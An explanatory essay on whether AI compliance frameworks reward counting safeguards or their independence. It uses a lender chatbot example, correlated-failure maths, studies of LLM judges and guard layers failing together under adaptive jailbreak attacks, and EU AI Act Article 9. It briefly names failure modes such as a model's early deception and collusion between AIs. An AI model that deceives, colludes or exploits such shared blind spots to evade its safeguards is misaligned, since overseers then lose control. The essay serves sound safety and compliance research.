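# Do AI compliance frameworks reward the number of safeguards or their independence?

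## What is the difference between many safeguards and independent safeguards?

AI compliance frameworks are the laws, standards and supervisory rules under which organisations control the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The best known include the European Union's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Bank and insurance regulators also have their own expectations. These frameworks differ a good deal in legal force and detail, but most require an organisation to show what it does to keep its AI from causing harm, and the easiest thing to show is a list of safeguards.

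A safeguard, or control, is any technical or organisational measure that an organisation takes to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers and a rule that a member of staff must approve every loan refusal. Because single measures are unreliable, safety engineers combine several, a strategy they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than a hundred expert contributors, defines this strategy in its glossary as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that if one fails the others remain. The strategy depends on the safeguards being independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. A list of safeguards, however long, does not show whether they are independent.

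### A lender's chatbot

Suppose a lender's website has a chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers customers' questions about balances, repayments and loans. The chatbot must not give unlawful credit advice, such as telling an applicant that her religion counts against her or recommending a product that the lender has no licence to advise on. The model occasionally drafts such an answer anyway, so the lender adds filters that read the customer's question or the draft reply and block the exchange when they detect a problem.

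Each filter has a miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it lets through. At a miss rate of 10%, one unlawful draft in ten reaches the customer if nothing else stops it. The misses usually have a pattern. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses "failure mode" for a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The paper is about techniques for making AI models themselves behave safely, but the idea applies equally to filters. A filter may work in English and fail in Polish, or miss bad advice whenever the customer pretends to be asking for a friend.

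Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose that without filters the chatbot would give unlawful advice in 1,000 conversations a year, and that the filters together stop 950 of these cases. The residual risk is the remaining 50 cases, weighted by how much damage each one does. It depends on the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every filter misses, which is 5% here.

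An audit may never measure that figure. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to the relevant standards, policies or procedures. If the lender's policy is to have filters, it conforms by having them, whether 50 or 500 customers a year get unlawful advice.

### When miss rates multiply

If two filters fail independently, the chance that both miss the same harmful draft is the product of their miss rates. If each misses 10% of harmful drafts, 1% get through both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Each additional independent filter with the same miss rate cuts that share to a tenth.

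People stack mediocre safeguards because of this multiplication. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of total failure stays at 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

Real safeguards mostly sit somewhere between those extremes, and for a pair of them there is an exact formula. Score each harmful draft 1 for a filter if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter catches it. The average score is the filter's miss rate, p, and the standard deviation of such a 0/1 score is √(p(1−p)). The joint miss rate is the average of the two scores multiplied together. By the definition of correlation, that average equals the product of the separate averages plus the correlation, ρ, times the two standard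 deviations:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If each filter has a 10% miss rate and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both miss a draft is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, which is 5.5 times the 1% rate under independence. Once one filter has missed a draft, the other misses it 55% of the time rather than 10%. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the reliability engineers Rausand and Lundteigen call this positive dependence, meaning that the failure of one item raises the probability that the other has failed too.

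The size of ρ can mislead when the filters differ in quality. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, gives the highest value that ρ can reach for two miss rates with p₁ ≤ p₂:

highest possible ρ = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

If two filters have equal miss rates, the correlation between their misses can be as high as 1. For a good filter that misses 2% of drafts and a poor one that misses 20%, the maximum is only about 0.29. At that maximum, the poor filter misses every draft the good one misses, so it adds no protection. But a correlation of 0.29 looks modest to anyone who does not know the maximum.

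### Common causes and two lenders

Correlation measures how much failures coincide but doesn't explain why. Engineers usually explain it as common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness or a dependency. Rausand and Lundteigen remark that the term still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis, but they split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, and the coupling factor is whatever the safeguards have in common that exposes them all to it, such as the same design, software, procedures, staff or location. At the lender, the root cause might be a language model that classifies "suppose a friend of mine..." as harmless fiction, and the coupling factor would be that every filter runs on that model.

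*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes two couplings that a chatbot's safeguards could have. Layers that use the same model family are vulnerable to the same deceptive input. Layers can also fail in the same language. If the filter on questions cannot parse Telugu in Latin script, the filter on answers probably cannot either, and miss rates from English tests then don't predict how the filters will perform. A cascade, in which one safeguard's failure causes the next to fail, is a separate mechanism. For example, if the chatbot's log breaks, the employee who samples conversations has nothing to read. Most definitions of common-cause failure exclude cascades, but cascades also undermine independence.

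To see what a common cause does to more than two filters, it helps to have a simple approximation. Engineers have long used one with a single parameter, β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause; Rausand and Lundteigen trace it to K. N. Fleming in 1975. Adapted to n filters with the same miss rate p, it reads:

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

The term βp covers the drafts that get past all the filters because of the shared weakness. The other term covers the drafts that every filter misses for separate reasons, so multiplying the probabilities still works for them.

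Two hypothetical lenders use the same chatbot. Lender A has four filters, all of them prompts to the same language model. One checks the customer's question, one checks the draft answer, one checks the draft's tone towards protected groups, and one checks the draft again as a second opinion. Lender B has two filters of different kinds. One is a fixed set of rules that blocks any answer naming a product or eligibility condition that isn't in an approved text, and the other is a language model that checks the draft's meaning. Each of the six filters misses 10% of what it should catch. The values of β are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism.

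| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | 4 | 2 |
| Miss rate of each filter | 10% | 10% |
| Share of failures with a common cause, β | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Joint miss rate if failures were independent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Common-cause term, βp | 5% | 0.5% |
| Separate-failures term, ((1−β)p)ⁿ | 0.0006% | 0.9% |
| Joint miss rate | about 5% | about 1.4% |

Of 1,000 unlawful drafts a year, about 50 reach customers at Lender A and about 14 at Lender B. Yet A ranks first if we count filters, and also if we multiply the filters' individual miss rates. Multiplying makes A look a hundred times safer than B, and it understates the share of unlawful drafts that get past all of A's filters by a factor of 500.

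Almost all of A's residual risk comes from the common-cause term, which more filters of the same kind do not reduce. With only two of its filters, A would let through 5.25%; the other two lower this to 5.0%, and no number of further copies can lower it more. Every filter also blocks some harmless conversations. In a simulation with assumed detection rates, Darapaneni and colleagues find that one filter on questions and one on answers together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

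Four filters can still outperform two. If A ran its filters on different enough foundations to lower β to about 0.14, its joint miss rate would match B's, and at any lower β, A would have the lower rate. The ranking therefore depends on β, which neither lender includes in its list of controls.

The approximation is crude because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, it always assumes that a common cause disables every channel. A real weakness might disable only two of A's filters, in which case A does better than 5%. But the general picture is realistic. In Yang's tests, two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions missed 5.2% together. A rule-based layer and one such judge, with similar individual miss rates, missed only 1.3% together.

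### Five levels of evidence

An assessor who visits the two lenders can ask for evidence of five kinds, each harder to produce than the one before.

| Level | What the evidence shows | What Lender A could produce | Ordinary audit practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The safeguard exists | A register of four filters, each with an owner | Yes |
| 2 | Its design suits the harm | A description of what each filter looks for, and why that should stop unlawful credit advice | Yes |
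| 3 | It operates | Logs of all four filters running on every conversation in the period | Yes |
| 4 | It reduces risk alone | A test in which each filter misses 10% of unlawful drafts | Not as a rule |
| 5 | It reduces risk together with the others | A test of all four filters on the same drafts, in which 5% get past every one | No |

The first three levels come from financial auditing. The contents list of the 2004 US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website, has separate headings for testing whether controls are designed effectively and whether they operate effectively. The US audit standards that Justia (2010) reproduces define control risk as the risk that a company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Under these standards, that risk depends on how effectively the controls are designed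 and operated.

Current practice doesn't examine overlap any further, because auditors want only reasonable assurance that a risk is under control, and testing redundant controls costs money. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for such audits in the United States, an auditor who finds that one company-wide control sufficiently addresses a risk need not test any others that relate to it. The auditor then has no occasion to find out whether the redundant controls would fail at the same time as the main one. Financial auditors do take one common cause of failure seriously. A chief executive may be able to push a transaction past every check, and the standard requires auditors to evaluate whether the company's controls address the risk that management will override other controls.

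Information security has come somewhat closer to measuring results. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* describes three types of metrics in NIST's older guidance, which Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) has since replaced. Implementation metrics track whether controls are in place, effectiveness metrics measure the results of controls, and impact metrics measure what security events do to the organisation. Effectiveness metrics can supply evidence at level 4. Impact metrics reflect the whole set of controls at once, but only after something has gone wrong, and they do not show which controls overlapped.

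For AI, level 4 is already hard to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Yang observes that when developers do publish a figure, it is usually the accuracy of a check measured alone. That figure would not distinguish the two lenders, because all six filters score the same 10% at level 4. Lender A looks stronger at levels 1 to 3, with four sound entries to the other lender's two, and the other lender looks stronger only at level 5.

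### Independent safeguards and independent assessors

"Independent" has another, probably more familiar, meaning in compliance work. An independent assessor did not build the system under review and has no stake in it. The PCAOB requires auditors to be independent in this sense. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, also gives independent third-party testers an important role because they can help validate developers' claims.

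Whether safeguards are independent of each other is a separate question from whether their assessor is independent of the lender. An outside firm with no ties to Lender A could confirm that each of its four filters exists and runs, and report this honestly, but the filters would still fail together. Lender B's filters would mostly fail separately even if only B's own staff had ever examined them. The assessor's independence affects how much a regulator should trust the evidence, but it changes how many unlawful answers reach customers only if the assessor finds a problem and the lender fixes it.

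An auditor's choice of AI model connects the two meanings of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software security, argues that developing, reviewing and attacking a program make it safer only because those stages fail independently, and that this independence is lost when similar AI models do all three jobs. The same could happen in an audit. If the outside firm generates its test questions with the model that runs Lender A's filters, the firm is still formally independent but shares the filters' blind spots, so it may not ask about the imaginary friend.

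### The case for counting

Counting safeguards has merits, and it would be strange for a framework to start at level 5. Counting takes little effort, and a small firm can do it without a laboratory. Two auditors who check whether a filter exists will nearly always agree, while no one can promise that level of agreement on an estimate of β.

Counting safeguards also helps identify organisations that lack basic ones, such as a lender with no filter, for which the correlation between filters is irrelevant. Singapore AISI thinks that established methods such as fine-tuning, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and it asks for research into why organisations leave safeguards out or apply too few.

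Counting safeguards also has some mathematical support. Filters used together can never miss more than the best of them misses alone, so adding a filter cannot raise the joint miss rate as long as the others stay the same. An organisation that lists one working filter with a 10% miss rate has shown that its joint miss rate is at most 10%. But the list doesn't show how far below 10% the rate is, if at all. Going by the list alone, Lender A's joint miss rate could be 10% if its four filters always fail together, 0.01% if they fail independently, or even lower if each filter tends to catch what the others miss.

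Many safeguards on a typical list are unrelated because they address different problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for AI agents, describes layers of defence as complements, each aimed at a different failure mode, and warns designers against treating them as substitutes. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the model's safety training and the filters on questions and answers stop none of a user's attempts to retrieve documents he has no right to see, while access control on the documents stops 98%. A lender needs that control whatever its credit-advice filters do, and the control should not be marked down because no other safeguard addresses the same harm. For harms like this, a count works tolerably well if it measures how many harms have at least one working safeguard, rather than how many safeguards there are. Lender A's four filters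 would score one on that count because they all address the same harm.

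## Do the safeguards around AI systems fail independently?

The figures for the two lenders used assumed values for how much their filters' failures overlap. A few researchers have measured such overlap, and they mostly find that similar components fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The main measurements for safeguards around AI systems come from two 2026 papers, neither of which covers a product in commercial use. Older research on software is useful background because engineers once assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

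### Separately written programs

N-version programming is a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss the work. The program was a simplified anti-missile system that checks radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

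Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because using the same set for all of them would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its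 numbers.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson defended their experiment against criticism from supporters of N-version programming. They had originally claimed only that multiple versions were less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they were useless, and had allowed that the result might not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software whose failures must be extraordinarily rare.

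Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200-case entry test. On the million cases that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that runs through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agent systems did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

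Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times by itself. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

Because a single specification might be unusual, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain, and the overlap was greater on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of correct results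 from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, this proportion dropped to 24%.

Nogueira and colleagues also varied how they prompted the models, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning or for an unconventional solution, but this made almost no difference to the overlap. The result is discouraging for Lender A, whose four filters are four prompts to one model, although writing code is a different task from screening a chatbot's answers.

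### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang measured five actual safeguards, gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, each labeled "allow", "warn" or "block", and 560 were labeled "block". One gate was a fixed set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them Anthropic's Claude models and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

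The table sets the joint miss rates already given for Yang's two main pairs beside the rates that multiplication predicts:

| | Rules and one judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Joint miss rate observed | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

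The last row is a measure that Yang introduces for this purpose. It converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it, if each layer had the set's typical miss rate:

number of multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If two layers miss independently, the joint miss rate is g² and the measure equals 2. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and ln(0.0518)/ln(0.105) = −2.96/−2.25 = 1.32. For the rules and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) = −4.38/−2.13 = 2.06. This value is slightly above 2 because the pair missed seven actions together, fewer than the roughly eight expected if they missed independently.

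So the second judge was worth about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Adding a third judge from the same vendor only reduced the joint misses from 29 to 26.

Two layers that overlap completely score 1 only if their miss rates are equal. The more the rates differ, the higher the minimum possible score. On one group of actions where the rules missed about half of what they should have blocked, the minimum was between 1.5 and 1.7, so we can learn little from a score of 1.75 there. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to every score.

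Using judges from different vendors did not restore independence either. Yang ran a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 431 of the actions that should be blocked. The DeepSeek and OpenAI judges together counted as 1.26 layers, compared with 1.83 for the DeepSeek judge and the rules.

Other work on language models suggests that this is a general pattern. Yang cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which two models from different vendors, when both got a question wrong, gave the same answer more than half the time. A 2026 paper by Kohli on panels of AI judges is titled *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It is less clear whether better models will help. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models among the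 twelve they studied had more distinctive failures when paired with other models. They used a different measure, and most of their models were small or already old, so I would not rely on either trend.

The contrast between rules and judges is better supported, since it reappeared when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions. But only seven cases got past both the rules and the judge, so the 95% interval for that pair is wide, from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every gate missed most cases, the pairs with rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

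### What a layer adds

Yang also tested whether a gate's accuracy when used alone, the figure developers tend to publish, predicts how much it adds to a set. Yang added one more gate to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the new gate blocked after the group had let them through. The rules and the average fourth judge had nearly the same miss rates when used alone, 13.9% and 13.3%. Yet across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, and a fourth judge caught 22.

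Improving one layer can also add nothing to the combined system. When Yang gave the rules an extra pack for cloud systems, the rules' own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. All four judges had already caught nearly everything the pack newly caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, still contributed nine catches. These are only one pack and one list, but they show that a layer's accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to what it adds.

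The results also depend on what counts as a catch. A gate could allow an action, block it, or refer it to a human for review. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and no other gate referred more than 17. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions and was the most accurate of the four if referrals count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and did not stand out if they count as misses.

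Yang found that counting referrals as catches reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most often. That judge appeared to add 21 catches to those made by the three Claude models, but eight were only referrals. Without referrals, the apparent advantage of using a judge from another vendor fell by half. How well a referral protects people depends on the human who receives it, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. A lender that counts referrals as catches by its chatbot filter would need to know that someone reads the referred answers and stops the bad ones.

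Yang detected no link between the misses of the rules and those of the judges, but a link can go undetected in a small sample. Before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang therefore set a standard for independence based on the odds ratio. This ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. A pair counted as practically independent only if the whole 90% interval for its odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

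None of the four pairs met the standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is too wide to rule out much. Three of the four pairs had too little data to pass even if their measured ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30, but Yang rejected that test because a pair of judges that clearly fail together also passed it. Yang detected no coupling between rules and judges, but the data do not establish that they fail independently.

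### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result in a harder setting. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an open chat model and measured how often an attacker still got harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests. The safeguards were two filters on the wording of the request, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a prompt that reminds the model to refuse, a comparison of the model's answers to several altered copies of the request, and a separate guard model that screens requests and answers. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced and adapted to it.

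Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people use "diversity" for three different quantities:

- **Co-vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker can prepare separately for each.
- **Co-failure:** whether two safeguards fail on the identical input. The joint miss rate measures this.
- **Residual of the assembled set:** how often the attacker succeeds against all the safeguards running together.

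None of these can substitute for another. For example, one wording of a request may beat the first safeguard and a different wording may beat the second, but each safeguard would have caught the wording that beat the other. Co-vulnerability is then high and co-failure is low.

For co-vulnerability, the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, and any two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094. No pair was distinguishable from two runs of the attack on the unprotected model. The experiment therefore cannot attribute the correlation to weaknesses shared by any particular pair, although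 a correlation near 0.6 is still far from the zero expected of independent safeguards.

Correlations between safeguards' failures can be misleading evidence about their independence. On 800 shared inputs, four of the seven safeguards almost never changed what the model did, and two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. In the co-vulnerability test, the guard model had correlations close to zero with the others because it stopped nearly everything, leaving few failures to correlate.

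The safeguards' combined performance matters most to a deployer. Without the guard model, the attacker beat the other six safeguards together on 57% of requests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, and 47% of requests had beaten all six when each was tested separately. Layering therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 points predicted from the separate tests. With the guard model included, the attacker succeeded on about 2% of requests, no clear improvement on the 3% for the guard model alone.

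That 3% depended on the kind of attack. Against a second kind, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard model let through 19%. The full set of layers also refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate tests.

Yang found a pair with no detectable overlap, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair they could distinguish from their control. Several differences in design could explain the different results. Yang's gates read the proposed action directly, and the rules use no language model. Most of the safeguards in the other experiment work on or through one target model, so that model's weaknesses can affect all the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected this to be the main cause, but they say their data do not establish it. Testing this would require changing the target model while keeping the safeguards the same.

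The results also depend on whether someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. Yang tested a fixed set of dangerous actions, which nobody rewrote to get past the gates. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. An adaptive attacker looks for cases that every safeguard misses, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic. Yang's figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when customers get unlawful advice by accident, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's to what happens when people try to extract it. However, both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and date from 2023. The attack succeeded so rarely on Llama-2-7b-chat that the comparison between pairs was too noisy to be conclusive.

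### Hard cases and weak safeguards

It is tempting to conclude from a high joint miss rate that two safeguards share a faulty part. They may instead be facing the same hard cases. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed how this works for separately written programs, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies their model to AI systems that write and check software. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that two filters miss a given case. Even if the filters fail independently on each individual case, over all cases

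joint miss rate = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive whenever the cases that are harder for one filter tend to be harder for the other too.

Suppose that one unlawful draft in ten is subtle. Each of two filters misses 70% of the subtle drafts and 3.3% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. The filters share no components, and their failures are independent once we know whether a draft is subtle. Their joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.033², which is 5.0% instead of the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Differences in difficulty alone produce almost the same figures as Yang's two judges.

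It is unknown how much of the real overlap comes from difficulty. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other gates were used to identify the hard cases and how referrals were counted. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, which reduced the average correlation by 71% on one model and 34% on the other. Neither paper shows that a shared mechanism causes the remaining overlap.

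Unlawful advice is just as bad for customers whether the filters missed it because they share a faulty component or because the drafts are hard to judge, but the remedy depends on the cause. If two filters share a faulty component, replacing it in one of them should help. If the drafts are hard for language models in general, another vendor's model will probably miss them too, and the lender needs a different kind of check, such as a list of approved texts. A case that is hard for one kind of check can be easy for another. In Yang's data, the actions that the rules missed gave little indication of which ones the judges would find hard.

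But a check of a different kind also has to catch enough of what it should block. On Yang's actions involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of what they should have blocked. If rules with that miss rate were paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, 5.6% would get through even if the two failed independently (0.53 × 0.105). Adding a second judge instead lowered the joint miss rate to 5.2%, even though its misses overlapped with the first judge's. Rules with a judge beat two judges in all twelve comparisons on another of Yang's collections of actions, but in at most one of twelve on the cloud collection. An audit that rewarded only independence would therefore rate the worse pair higher on the cloud collection.

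### Failure modes that nobody can yet test

Some safeguards have no joint failures to count because the harm they are meant to prevent has not happened. Dung and Mai compare the failure modes of seven techniques meant to stop highly capable AI systems from causing catastrophes. They do this by reasoning instead of experiment, asking for each technique whether any of seven conditions could make it fail.

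Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from human raters (RLHF), another AI (RLAIF) or a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong). In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can handle, then trains a stronger AI on the results. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

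| | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between AIs | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Checking is as hard as doing | Training generalises unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
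| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three feedback techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, share five failure modes. Every condition that could defeat RLHF could also defeat the other two, so a developer that uses all three can list three safeguards but has little extra protection if one of those conditions arises. AI debate and representation engineering make a better pair in theory, because the only weakness they clearly share is unsafe generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques.

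These entries are judgements without probabilities attached, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques with the same "yes" might still fail on different occasions. The row for iterated amplification may also be too favourable, since they write that the technique could be prone to deception and collusion.

The table shows a practical difficulty with choosing safeguards for their independence. Scientist AI and iterated amplification overlap least with the feedback techniques developers already use, but they are also the two that Dung and Mai mark as too costly. They expect private AI companies to be unwilling to pay because they fear falling behind competitors.

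## What does the EU AI Act require providers to show about their safeguards?

A company that fears falling behind its competitors may still pay for better safeguards if the law requires all the companies to do so. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is such a law. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets or uses it under its own name.

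The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

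A chatbot that only answers questions about loans would probably not count as high-risk, but Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Suppose that Lenders A and B each bought the chatbot from a software company and now also use it to score applicants. Under Article 25, each lender becomes the chatbot's provider because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Each lender then has to manage the chatbot's risks to fundamental rights, including advice that discriminates against an applicant.

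### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9, on risk management, is the main provision about safeguards, and the 2026 amendment left its wording unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* requires providers, throughout a system's life, to identify and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to adopt "appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Paragraph 5 requires them to bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no minimum number of measures.

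The residual risk from unlawful advice depends on the filters' joint miss rate, which can't be calculated from their individual miss rates alone. So a provider can't apply paragraph 5 sensibly without some idea of how its safeguards fail together. The condition on overall risk also applies to hazards in combination, at least in principle. If one language model both scores the applicants and filters the answers, a fault in it could produce unfair scores and unlawful advice at once, and a provider that assesses each hazard separately might miss this.

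However, paragraph 5 doesn't specify how to reach the judgement, what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. In practice, the provider decides. The paragraph does rank types of measure. Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. They should also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. A lender might therefore limit the chatbot to approved texts before adding any filter. This ranking tends to produce safeguards of different kinds, which worked well together in most of Yang's experiments, but a provider can follow it without checking whether the safeguards share a weakness.

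Paragraph 8 is more demanding because it requires providers to test the system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers therefore can't adjust a threshold to fit the results, but they still choose what to measure. Suppose both lenders decide that at most 2% of unlawful drafts may reach customers, and each tests its chatbot on the same drafts with all filters running. Lender B passes with 1.4% and Lender A fails with 5%. If they instead require each filter to catch at least 90% of unlawful drafts, all six filters pass. Another lender might set thresholds only for the accuracy of its credit scores and never test its filters.

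Testing the complete chatbot fits the Act's text best, since Article 9 requires tests of "high-risk AI systems" and the filters are part of the system. Counting the drafts that get past every safeguard measures the joint miss rate directly, so providers don't need to estimate β or a correlation.

It is harder to decide which drafts to test, because safeguards that seldom fail together in ordinary use may fail together under attack. Article 9 ties the risk management measures to risks that arise when people use the system as intended. It addresses foreseeable misuse in a separate step, where the provider estimates and evaluates risks. Paragraph 5 then requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" in both steps, which seems to cover misuse too. A lender's tests should therefore probably include customers who try to trick the chatbot, though the article doesn't specify how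 hard those customers should try.

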